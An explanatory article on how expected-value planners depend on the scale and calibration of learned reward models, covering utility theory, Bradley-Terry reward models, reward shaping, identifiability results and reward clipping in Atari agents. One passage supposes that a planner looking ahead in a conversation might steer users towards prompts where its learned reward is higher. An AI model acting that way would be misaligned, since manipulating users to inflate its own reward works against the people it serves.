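# How sensitive expected-value planning is to the scale and calibration of learned reward models

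## What do the numbers mean to a planner that maximises expected value?

An expected-value planner chooses between actions whose results are uncertain. It assigns a number to each possible result, multiplies it by the result's probability, adds up the products for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 proposed this method to resolve a puzzle about gambling (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2005, *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*). It now underlies game-playing programs, much of robotics and a good part of language-model training.

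In a game, a programmer can set the rewards by hand, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody has a formula for how helpful a reply is, so developers of language models train a reward model, a learned function that assigns a number to an outcome, a step of behaviour or a reply. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies. The planner treats the learned numbers exactly as it would treat hand-written ones. Whether that is safe depends on their scale, meaning how far apart they are, and their calibration, meaning how well the preference rates they predict match the rates at which people choose each reply.

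### One calculation by hand

An outcome is one way things can turn out. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a medical operation counts as one. Utility is a number that represents an outcome's worth when someone has to choose.

*Board Games*, a set of university lecture slides (Helmert, 2025), gives the example of an investor who can afford one share. A share in the first company gains 2 with probability 30%, gains 1 with probability 60%, and otherwise stays where it is, so its expected gain is 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.2. A share in the second gains 4 with probability 20%, gains 2 with probability 30%, and loses 1 with probability 50%, so its expected gain is 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The investor buys the first because its expected gain is higher, although the second has the largest possible gain.

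Unlike money, most things a planner has to value have no built-in scale. Suppose a planner values three outcomes at 0, 40 and 100. It can have the middle outcome for sure, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is more than 40, so the planner gambles.

The two options tie when the chance of the best outcome is 40%, since 0.4 × 100 = 40. This is the break-even probability of the middle outcome. The gamble has the higher expected value if the real chance is above 40%, and the sure thing does if it is below. When the gamble is even, the planner can make the same choice by comparing the step from worst to middle, which is 40, with the step from middle to best, which is 60. An even gamble beats the sure thing exactly when the upper step is larger.

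Many planners act over a series of steps. The terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and feedback. A reward is the number for a single step (or, with language models, often for a whole reply). The return is the sum of the rewards over a series of steps, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of 10, 0 and 20 make a return of 10 + 0 + 0.81 × 20 = 26.2. The return plays the role that utility plays in a one-off choice. A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation, an action or a probability for each action. Different runs of one policy can produce different returns, so the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

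### Order and distance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who ranks three holiday destinations, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. The ranking is ordinal information, because it shows which of two destinations is better but not by how much. Bangkok might be almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Information about the relative size of those gaps is cardinal.

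Any numbers that rise in the right order represent a ranking equally well, so a monotone transformation, which changes the numbers but keeps their order, loses no information about the ranking. It can, however, change which gamble has the higher average. An even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers record only an order, the 5 could be replaced with a 10 without changing the ranking of the outcomes, and the second gamble would then average 5 and look better.

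Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that we can measure the distances between outcomes by offering gambles. We ask the traveller what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would be exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If the answer is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The second scale is the first multiplied by 4 with 1 added, a positive affine transformation, so the two are as equivalent as Celsius and Fahrenheit. The break-even probability stays the same whichever zero and unit we choose.

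### What the axioms deliver

All this assumes that the traveller weighs gambles by their expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for doing so in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They treated the subject mainly in words in the first edition and added the axiomatic derivation as an appendix to the second. The modern textbook version places four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries.

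- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. (In other words, a break-even probability exists.)
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third outcome does not reverse the preference between them.

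A person whose preferences meet all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some assignment of numbers to outcomes. Only positive affine transformations of those numbers represent the same preferences when used to calculate expected utility. The differences between the numbers therefore show which lotteries the person would choose over others.

The conditions can be disputed. People object to continuity when one of the outcomes is death, because no chance of dying, however small, seems worth taking for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds well to this objection by pointing out that the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

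Independence fits people's choices less well. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the early 1950s with a pair of choices, one version of which uses 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first answer requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utilities satisfy both conditions, so a reward model cannot learn a utility scale of this kind for someone who stands by both answers.

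### Why economists quarrelled over it

Before the theorem, economists had been moving away from numerical utility. Nineteenth-century economists had thought of utility as an index of satisfaction. Then Vilfredo Pareto and his successors showed that a theory of what consumers buy needs only a ranking of the baskets of goods they could buy. By the 1930s many economists regarded anything beyond a ranking as unscientific, because choices between sure things reveal only a ranking. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, notes that numerical utility came back into use almost as soon as the profession seemed to have got rid of it. Milton Friedman, Leonard Savage and Jacob Marschak were early supporters of expected utility theory. Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic, according to Moscati (2016) in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*.

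Some economists thought the utility in expected-utility theory measured satisfaction, as in the older theory, some thought it was a new kind of cardinal utility, and some thought it was still ordinal. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace much of the confusion to two technical points.

The axioms of expected utility start from only an ordering of lotteries, and a lottery's expected utility is one of many ways to number that ordering. The exponential of expected utility would rank the lotteries just as well. The utilities of outcomes are therefore cardinal only relative to the expected-utility formula. This restriction doesn't affect an expected-value planner, because it uses that formula.

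The second point is about what differences in utility measure. Compare an even gamble between outcomes w and z with an even gamble between y and x. If a person prefers the first, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

and rearranging gives

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

The algebra does not show that the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. The traveller who wants a 3/4 chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok may love Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or may hate gambling, and the utility of Bangkok is 0.75 either way. In *Between Worlds*, Moscati and Zappia (2024) credit Daniel Ellsberg with first clarifying this sense of "utility", in 1954. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, the view that prevailed is that the numbers are cardinal in the mathematical sense but are not the older index of goodness.

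A planner only has to choose between gambles, so it is enough for its numbers to represent which gambles people would accept. If the numbers instead measure how strongly people feel, or how reliably they pick one reply over another, we need a further argument to show that they also represent which gambles those people would accept.

Reward models commonly learn from many people at once, but people's answers provide no common unit for comparing their preferences. Two travellers can give the same ranking and the same 3/4 even if one thinks the three cities range from living hell to a dream come true and the other thinks they range from bad to quite bad.

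### How a reward model gets its numbers

In outline, training on comparisons starts with a person seeing a prompt and two replies, A and B, and picking one. A neural network assigns each reply a reward, r(A) and r(B). A formula turns the two rewards into a predicted probability that the person picks A, and training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become more probable. After many thousands of comparisons, the network can score replies that nobody has compared.

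The formula is almost always the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) call the Bradley–Terry model the de facto standard for learning utilities from pairwise preferences. The model's probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, 88% when A leads by 2 and 95% when A leads by 3. When A wins a comparison, the training loss is log(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), which is 0.69 at equal rewards and falls to 0.05 once A leads by 3. Each comparison therefore pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, by more if the model favoured the loser and by less if it was already confident in the winner.

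The differences between the trained model's rewards do have a definite meaning, as long as the formula is right: if people pick A over B three times in four, the fitted difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. But a single answer doesn't show how strong a preference is. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has not revealed which preference is stronger. Without some extra signal, the model has to infer strength from how the comparisons fit together. The resulting unit comes from how consistently people choose, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from the gambles people accept.

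### Three planners

Tree search with chance nodes is the simplest expected-value planner. A program lays out its possible moves, the chance events that may follow, such as a dice roll, the moves after those, and so on down to positions that it scores with a number. It then works back up the tree, taking the highest value where it chooses a move and the probability-weighted average at each chance node. In one of Helmert's trees, a chance node leads to 9 with probability 0.3 and to 6 with probability 0.7, so its value is 6.9.

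Averaging makes the distances between values matter, as well as their order. In another lecture, *Expecti-Max Search for Stochastic Games*, Weld (2016) compares two moves, one leading to 0 or 40 and the other to 20 or 30. If an opponent always picks the worse result, the second move is better, 20 against 0, and any numbers in the same order would lead to the same choice. If a fair coin picks, the averages are 20 and 25, and the second move still wins. Squaring every number keeps their order but changes the averages to 800 and 650, so the first move wins.

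A reinforcement learning system tries actions, observes the returns and shifts its policy towards actions that do better on average. When developers apply this method to a language model, the model is the policy, its replies are the actions and a reward model supplies the reward. As in the three-outcome gamble, the choice is between a policy that produces an excellent reply half the time and a terrible one otherwise, and a policy that reliably produces middling replies.

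The simplest method is to sample several replies from a language model, score each with the reward model and keep the one with the highest score. The final selection uses only the order of the scores. But the consequences of a reply are often uncertain. Bold medical advice, for example, may cure the patient or do harm. A single score for that advice has to represent an average over the possible outcomes, and this average depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others, not just on their order.

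In each of these cases the planner relies on the distances between values, but the people who supplied the training data mostly just ranked the outcomes. Suppose they all ranked the three outcomes from earlier the same way. The values 0, 40 and 100 fit that ranking, and so do 0, 60 and 100. With the first set, the planner takes the even gamble between the best and worst outcomes, because its expected value of 50 exceeds the 40 assigned to the sure outcome. With the second, it keeps the sure outcome, which is now worth 60. This raises the questions of what justifies the distances a planner uses and how wrong they can be before it makes bad choices.

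## Which changes to the numbers can change a choice?

If a developer doubles every utility and then adds 5, the outcomes worth 0, 40 and 100 become worth 5, 85 and 205. The even gamble between the best and worst outcomes now averages 105 instead of 50, and the planner still chooses it because 105 is more than 85. If the developer takes square roots instead, the outcomes become worth 0, 6.32 and 10, and the planner chooses the sure outcome because the gamble averages only 5. Both changes keep the outcomes in order, but only doubling and adding is certain to preserve the planner's choices for any set of lotteries.

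### Why only positive affine transformations are safe

Write the new utility as v = a × u + b, where a is positive. Take a lottery over three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its new expected value is

p₁(a u₁ + b) + p₂(a u₂ + b) + p₃(a u₃ + b) = a(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃) + b(p₁ + p₂ + p₃).

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the new expected value is *a* times the old one, plus *b*. This holds for any number of outcomes. A lottery that had the higher expected value before the change still has it afterwards, and its lead is *a* times as large.

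To show that no other monotone transformation is safe, we need a formula for the break-even probability. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst one otherwise is exactly as good as the middle outcome when

q × u(best) + (1 − q) × u(worst) = u(middle).

Rearranging gives

q = (u(middle) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

A positive affine transformation of the utilities doesn't change the gap between the worst and middle outcomes as a fraction of the gap between the worst and best. For utilities of 0, 40 and 100, this fraction is 40/100. An added constant cancels out of both gaps, and a multiplier cancels out of the fraction.

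Now take any monotone transformation f that never changes a choice between lotteries. It cannot move a break-even probability either. If it moved one from 0.40 to 0.45, a gamble with a 42% chance of winning would beat the sure outcome before the change and lose to it afterwards. So pick a low outcome with utility L and a high one with utility H. For every outcome with a utility u between them, the fraction has to come out the same before and after:

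(f(u) − f(L)) / (f(H) − f(L)) = (u − L) / (H − L).

Solving for f(u) gives

f(u) = f(L) + (u − L) × (f(H) − f(L)) / (H − L),

which is a straight line in u. An outcome above H lies on the same line, as we can see by treating it as the best outcome and H as the middle one. The same trick works for an outcome below L. So f multiplies by a constant and adds a constant, and the multiplier is positive because f keeps the order. Any other monotone transformation moves at least one break-even probability, and it reverses the choice for every gamble whose chance of winning falls in the gap.

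The result is old. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) cites the appendix to von Neumann and Morgenstern's book for it.

The proof requires at least three outcomes of different worth. If a game can end only in a win or a loss, every order-preserving change is affine on those two numbers, so it can't alter the planner's choices. The proof also assumes that the planner could face any gamble. A planner that faces only gambles with a 90% chance of winning makes the same choices with 0, 40 and 100 as with their square roots. Finally, no order-preserving change can alter the choice between two gambles if one is at least as likely as the other to reach each level of worth (stochastic dominance).

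### Bending the scale changes the attitude to risk

The table applies several changes to the three outcomes. The logarithm is the natural one.

| Change to each utility | Worst, middle, best | Break-even probability | Choice when the gamble is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 40, 100 | 0.40 | Gamble |
| Double and add 5 | 5, 85, 205 | 0.40 | Gamble |
| Square | 0, 1,600, 10,000 | 0.16 | Gamble |
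| Square root | 0, 6.32, 10 | 0.632 | Sure outcome |
| Add 1, take the logarithm | 0, 3.71, 4.62 | 0.805 | Sure outcome |

Taking the square root reverses the choice for every gamble with a winning chance between 40% and 63.2%. At 50%, if the original numbers were right, the planner turns down a gamble worth 50 for a sure outcome worth 40. Squaring makes the planner accept gambles with a winning chance between 16% and 40%, all of which are worse than the sure outcome on the original scale.

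The direction of the mistake depends on whether the transformation is concave or convex. The square root and the logarithm are concave, meaning that each further unit of the old utility adds less to the new one. The middle outcome would keep its break-even probability if it lay on the straight line between the worst and best outcomes, but the graph of a concave function lies above that line, so the probability rises. A concave change can therefore switch the choice from the gamble to the sure outcome, but never the reverse. Squaring positive numbers is convex, so it lowers the break-even probability and can only switch the choice from the sure outcome to the gamble.

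Economists call the same shapes risk aversion and risk seeking. In 1964, the statistician John Pratt gave a precise way to compare two people's risk aversion. One person is more risk-averse than another if the first person's utility function is a concave transformation of the second's.

An error in the shape of a learned reward's scale therefore changes a planner's attitude to risk. Suppose a reward model ranks replies perfectly but scores excellent ones barely above good ones, while keeping bad ones far below. A planner that uses those scores will be more cautious than anyone intended, even if every comparison in the training data is correct. If the model instead exaggerates the gap between good and excellent replies, the planner will take too many risks.

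### Game trees with and without chance

In a game without chance, a program can use minimax search. It works back up the tree from the positions at the ends, called leaves, taking the highest value where it moves and the lowest where its opponent moves. Each step picks one of the values already there. If f is increasing, the larger of f(x) and f(y) is f applied to the larger of x and y, and the same goes for the smaller. So applying f to every leaf changes each position's value from v to f(v), all the way up to the root, and the program plays the same move.

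Applying f to numbers before averaging them can give a different result from applying it to their average. The average of 0 and 100 is 50, whose square root is 7.07, but the average of their square roots is 5. This is why squaring the leaves in Weld's small tree changed the move when a coin decided the result but not when an opponent did. A backgammon tree contains many such averages because there is a dice roll between one player's move and the next, and a single average can be enough to change the move at the root.

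Ballard (1983), in *The \*-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, added chance nodes with this averaging rule to minimax trees and marked them with an asterisk. He was mainly interested in how much of the tree a program can skip. An ordinary minimax program only has to compare values: it can stop examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it already has. At a chance node, one bad result is not enough to reject the move, because the other results may make up for it. Ballard therefore puts limits on the leaf values. Suppose they all lie between 0 and 10, and a chance node has four equally likely successors, two of which are worth 5 and 3. The node is worth 2 if both of the others are worth 0, and 7 if both are worth 10, so the program can abandon it if it already has an option worth at least 7. Because this calculation uses the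 sizes of the numbers, a monotone change can alter which branches the program examines as well as which move it makes.

*Effective Use of Transposition Tables in Stochastic Game Tree Search* (Veness and Blair, 2007) describes a program for a game called Dice. Two players take turns placing counters on a five-by-five grid, a die roll determines the row or column, and the first to get four in a row wins. Veness and Blair note that any monotonic transformation of the evaluation function would leave the best line of play unchanged in a game without chance, but that in Dice the evaluation has to be directly proportional to the expected final reward. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They trained a small neural network through self-play to estimate this expected reward.

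Proportionality is a stricter condition than the affine proof requires, since it rules out adding a constant. The stricter condition makes sense here because the program compares the actual results of finished games with the network's estimates for unfinished ones. Suppose it can take a certain draw, worth 0, or enter a position from which it wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, worth 0.2. Subtracting 0.3 from both values would not change its choice, but subtracting 0.3 only from the network's estimates lowers the position's value to −0.1, so the program takes the draw.

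An affine change is therefore safe only if it applies to every number the planner compares or adds together. If a developer combines a learned reward with a hand-written penalty for energy use, doubling the reward halves the penalty's relative weight. Language models trained with a KL penalty have the same problem, because that penalty has its own scale.

### Rewards that add up over time

A planner that acts over many steps adds up rewards, and sums, like averages, depend on the distances between rewards. Changing those distances can therefore change the planner's choice even when every outcome is certain. Suppose one course of action earns 9 and then 0, and another earns 4 and then 4. Without discounting, the returns are 9 and 8, so the planner takes the first. If every reward is replaced with its square root, the returns become 3 + 0 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4, so the planner takes the second.

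Adding rewards over two steps is like averaging the outcomes of an even gamble, because the sum of two numbers is twice their average. Comparing rewards of 9 and 0 with rewards of 4 and 4 is like comparing an even gamble between 9 and 0 with a certain 4. A concave change to the rewards therefore favours courses of action that spread them evenly over the steps, and a convex change favours those that concentrate them in a few.

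Transforming the whole return gives a different result. The square roots of 9 and 8 are 3 and 2.83, so the order stays the same. Any increasing function preserves the order of two totals, so applying one to the return doesn't change the planner's choice when the result of each course of behaviour is certain. When results depend on chance, the planner is choosing between lotteries over returns, and only positive affine changes are sure to preserve its choices. A developer cannot make a planner cautious about its total return by taking the square root of each step's reward, because that also changes how the planner trades one step against another when outcomes are certain.

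Even without chance, the rewards of single steps can't be changed freely. Skalse and colleagues consider someone who ranks every possible stretch of behaviour by its return, without making mistakes. The stretches can be of any length, including a single step, whose return is its own reward, and an empty one, whose return is 0. The ranking therefore fixes both the order of the rewards and which of them are above, below or exactly at zero. Any change that keeps the ranking must preserve both, except for steps that the environment makes impossible. Preserving both is enough in some environments but not in others. In the 9 and 0 example, taking the square root keeps the order and leaves zero at zero, but still reverses the choice. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant always keeps the ranking.

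Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the choice if every course of behaviour has the same number of steps, because each return changes by the same amount. If a task can end early, the constant can change the choice. Suppose one course earns 5 in a single step and stops, while another takes three steps and earns 1, 1 and 2, a total of 4. If we add 1 to every step, the returns become 6 and 7, and the planner switches to the longer course. If we subtract 1, they become 4 and 1, and it stays with the shorter one. A positive constant rewards the planner for each extra step, and if it is large enough, the planner will put off finishing for as long as it can.

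The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so training on comparisons of single steps leaves the zero of the scale undetermined. A reward model that scores ordinary steps at +1 fits the data exactly as well as one with every score lowered by 2, which puts ordinary steps at −1. A planner that adds up these scores will prolong its work under the first model and cut it short under the second.

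### Potential shaping

Some additions to the reward are harmless even though they differ from one step to the next, but a plain bonus for progress can change what a robot chooses. Suppose a robot starts at a door, can pass through a corridor, and finishes at a charging station. To help it learn faster, a developer gives it a bonus of 2.5 each time it enters the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking in and out of the corridor forever yields bonuses worth about 13. If reaching the station is worth 10 and walking carries no penalty, the robot will never arrive.

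The remedy is to charge the robot for leaving. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for a state where the task ends. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the developer adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 2 at the door, 5 in the corridor and 0 at the station.

- If the robot goes straight from the door to the station, the addition is 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2.
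- If it goes through the corridor, it gets 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and then 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. The second amount arrives one step later and counts for −4.5, so the total is again −2.
- If it enters the corridor, returns to the door and then goes to the station, it gets 2.5, −3.2 and −2, which count for 2.5, −2.88 and −1.62. The total is −2 once more.

When the robot leaves a state, it loses whatever it gained by entering it, so all that remains is minus the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this technique in 1999. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports their proof that it keeps the same policies optimal whatever the starting state and however the environment responds to actions.

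Potential shaping also explains when adding a constant is safe. In a task that never ends, we can add 1 to every reward by giving every state a potential of −10, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. If the task does end, the final state has a potential of 0, so the last step gets an addition of 10 instead of 1. That 10 is the discounted total the robot would have received from an extra 1 at that step and every later one. So a developer can add a constant to the rewards of a task with a variable length, as long as the last step also includes the discounted total of the additions that would have followed.

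The shaping has to use the planner's discount factor. If the developer computes the additions with 0.9 and the planner doesn't discount at all, the direct route's total changes by −2 and the corridor route's by 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. The gap of 0.5 may not matter, but it grows in proportion to the potentials. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the two discount factors differ, large enough potentials can make a different policy optimal in any environment where actions have some influence on what happens next.

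### When do two rewards rank every policy alike?

Besides scaling and shaping, one other change to a reward function preserves how it ranks policies. It is called redistribution over successor states, and it applies when the reward for an action depends on where the action leads. We can raise the reward for one possible result if we lower the reward for others so that the action's expected reward stays the same. Suppose an action leads to state X with probability 25% and to state Y with probability 75%, and earns 8 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y. Its expected reward is 2. If we instead give −10 for X and 6 for Y, the expected reward is still 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × 6 = 2, so an expected-value planner treats the two versions identically. We can also change the reward for impossible results freely.

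Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when we can turn one into the other by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over successor states. This holds within a given environment that has finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable.

The proof works much like the one for lotteries. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Multiplying each of these counts by the expected reward for that action in that state, then adding up the results, gives the policy's expected return. The expected return is therefore linear in the counts, just as a lottery's expected value is linear in its probabilities. Small changes to a policy's action probabilities can shift its counts slightly in any direction that the environment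 permits. This freedom rules out nonlinear transformations, so if two reward functions rank all policies alike, the expected returns under one must be a positive affine transformation of those under the other.

We can find which changes to the rewards leave every policy's expected return the same by counting. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 expected rewards, one for each action in each state. Skalse and Abate show that the expected returns of all the policies determine 31 independent combinations of these numbers. That leaves 9 independent ways to change the expected rewards without affecting any policy's return. Potential shaping supplies all 9, because it lets us choose 10 potentials as long as they average to zero over the starting states. Every change that preserves all the returns is therefore potential shaping, redistribution (which leaves the expected rewards as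 they were), or a combination of the two.

Preferences between lotteries over whole courses of behaviour leave less freedom than this to change the rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that these preferences determine the reward function up to positive scaling and a restricted form of potential shaping, apart from rewards for steps that can never occur. Redistribution can now change a choice, because a person can compare a course that reached X with one that reached Y, whereas a policy selects the action but cannot select its outcome. The potentials must also be equal in all starting states. Otherwise, the total rewards of courses that begin in different states shift by different amounts, which can change how the person ranks them. The ranking of policies isn't affected, because all policies start from the same distribution of states.

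Comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined in reward models for language-model replies. People usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every reply to that prompt doesn't change the comparison, even if the constant differs between prompts. Nor does it change which reply a planner chooses if the planner considers each prompt separately. In a long conversation, however, a reply influences what the user asks next, and a planner that looks ahead might steer the user towards prompts where the constant is high.

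The theorem also holds only for one environment at a time, which matters because of redistribution. Suppose the chance of reaching X rises from 25% to 50%. With rewards of 8 and 0 the action is now worth 4, and with −10 and 6 it is worth −2. The two reward functions were interchangeable, but now only the first makes the action worth taking. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function that was equivalent to the true one can assign any expected reward. So if the training data doesn't rule out redistribution, it doesn't guarantee how the learned reward will behave after the environment changes. Rewards that depend only on the state and the action avoid this problem because they leave nothing to redistribute.

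### Sharing only the best policy

Requiring two reward functions to rank all policies alike is demanding, and often it seems enough that they agree about which policies are optimal. Suppose an agent chooses once between three actions worth 100, 40 and 0. The first action is still the best if we change the values to 100, 99 and −1,000, or even to 100, 0 and 40.

For longer tasks, Skalse and Abate describe all the reward changes that keep the same policies optimal. We can assign each state any new value. For each action that was optimal before, the expected new reward plus the discounted value of the next state must equal the current state's value. For every other action, this sum must be lower, but it can be lower by any amount. This allows far more changes than scaling, shaping and redistribution do, because the new rewards can lose all information about how bad the other actions are.

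The distances between values matter even in a deterministic environment, because policies can randomise. If three actions have values of 100, 40 and 0, a policy that flips a coin between the best and worst actions beats one that always takes the middle action. If the values are 100, 60 and 0, it does worse. The optimal policy is to take the best action in both cases, but ranking the other policies correctly requires knowing the distances.

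A planner that always finds the best policy doesn't need the rest of the ranking. But Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so it may be wise to preserve the whole order. If training stops early or the best action is unavailable, the planner has to choose among inferior policies, and a reward function that is right only about the best policy can lead it to choose the worst.

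The size of a change to the rewards is a poor guide to whether it will change a choice. As Skalse and Abate point out, multiplying every reward by a huge positive constant can move the reward function arbitrarily far from the original, measured number by number, but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Two reward functions with tiny values can be almost identical by the same measure and still rank the policies in exactly opposite orders, if one is the negative of the other.

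## What happened when game-playing systems changed their reward scale?

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games. They wanted to use the same settings for every game, but scores vary widely in scale between games. In Pong, a player gains or loses one point at a time, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. So Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards during training, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, and leaving zero unchanged.

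### What clipping does to a gamble

Clipping never ranks a smaller reward above a larger one, but it isn't strictly monotone because it can make unequal rewards equal. Suppose one action earns 1 point for certain, and another has a 10% chance of earning 100 points and otherwise earns nothing. On the game's own score, the second action is better because it earns 10 points on average. Clipping reduces the 100 points to 1, so the second action is then worth 0.1, while the first is still worth 1. The chance of earning 100 points at which the two actions are equally good rises from 1% to 100%, so an agent trained on clipped rewards should turn down the gamble unless the 100 points are certain.

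Clipping can also change the best policy when outcomes are deterministic. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw. If the reward is the number of pins knocked down, the player should aim for all ten. With clipped rewards, any throw that knocks down at least one pin is optimal.

Mnih and colleagues acknowledged in their *Nature* article, in a passage reproduced in the study notes *Paper 35* (2020), that clipping could affect performance because the agent cannot tell rewards of different sizes apart. They clipped rewards anyway to make learning easier. A neural network learns by comparing its predictions with targets and adjusting its weights. Larger rewards produce larger errors, which cause larger adjustments, so a learning rate that works for Pong can make the weights jump wildly in Ms. Pac-Man. Van Hasselt, Guez and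 colleagues calculate in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling the targets quadruples the adjustments to a network's lower layers, because both the errors and the weights of the top layer double.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can determine whether a learning program finds that policy. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test of this on a small game called Catch, using a standard learning algorithm called A2C. The experiment multiplied the rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000, with 12 training runs for each. The average score was 0.993 with the original rewards, but only 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times larger and 0.008 with rewards 1,000 times smaller, both close to the scores of random play.

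### What happened when researchers removed the clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed replacing clipping with an affine change that adapts during training. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets. It trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ instead of the raw target Y, so the network always predicts numbers of moderate size.

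When the estimates of μ and σ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same in the original units. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network outputs 2, which stands for a value of 20. If μ then rises to 4 and σ to 40, an output of 2 would stand for 84. Pop-Art rescales the last layer so that the network outputs 0.4 instead, which stands for 40 × 0.4 + 4 = 20.

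In the 2026 experiment on Catch, adding Pop-Art raised the score with the enlarged rewards from 0.002 to 0.996. It made no difference with the reduced rewards and slightly lowered the score with the original ones, to 0.975.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested Pop-Art on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. They trained the system with clipping, without clipping, and with Pop-Art instead. To see whether a single learning rate could suit all the games, they measured the typical size of the adjustments in each. Across 95% of the games, the sizes varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with Pop-Art.

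Overall, the Pop-Art agent did slightly better than the clipped one. It scored at least as well on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was 0.4 percentage points on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100. But scores on some games rose or fell sharply, as these raw scores show.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
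| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,683 | 3,470 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping rewards made a ghost worth no more than a pellet and, as expected, the agent did not favour ghosts. With the real rewards, it learned to hunt them. Pong is a useful check because its rewards already lie between −1 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. The agents trained with and without clipping scored almost the same in that game.

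In Time Pilot, the agent did worse with the real rewards. It learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the agents' short time horizon is partly responsible. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they considered only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds. Clipping the rewards happened to favour the better long-term strategy.

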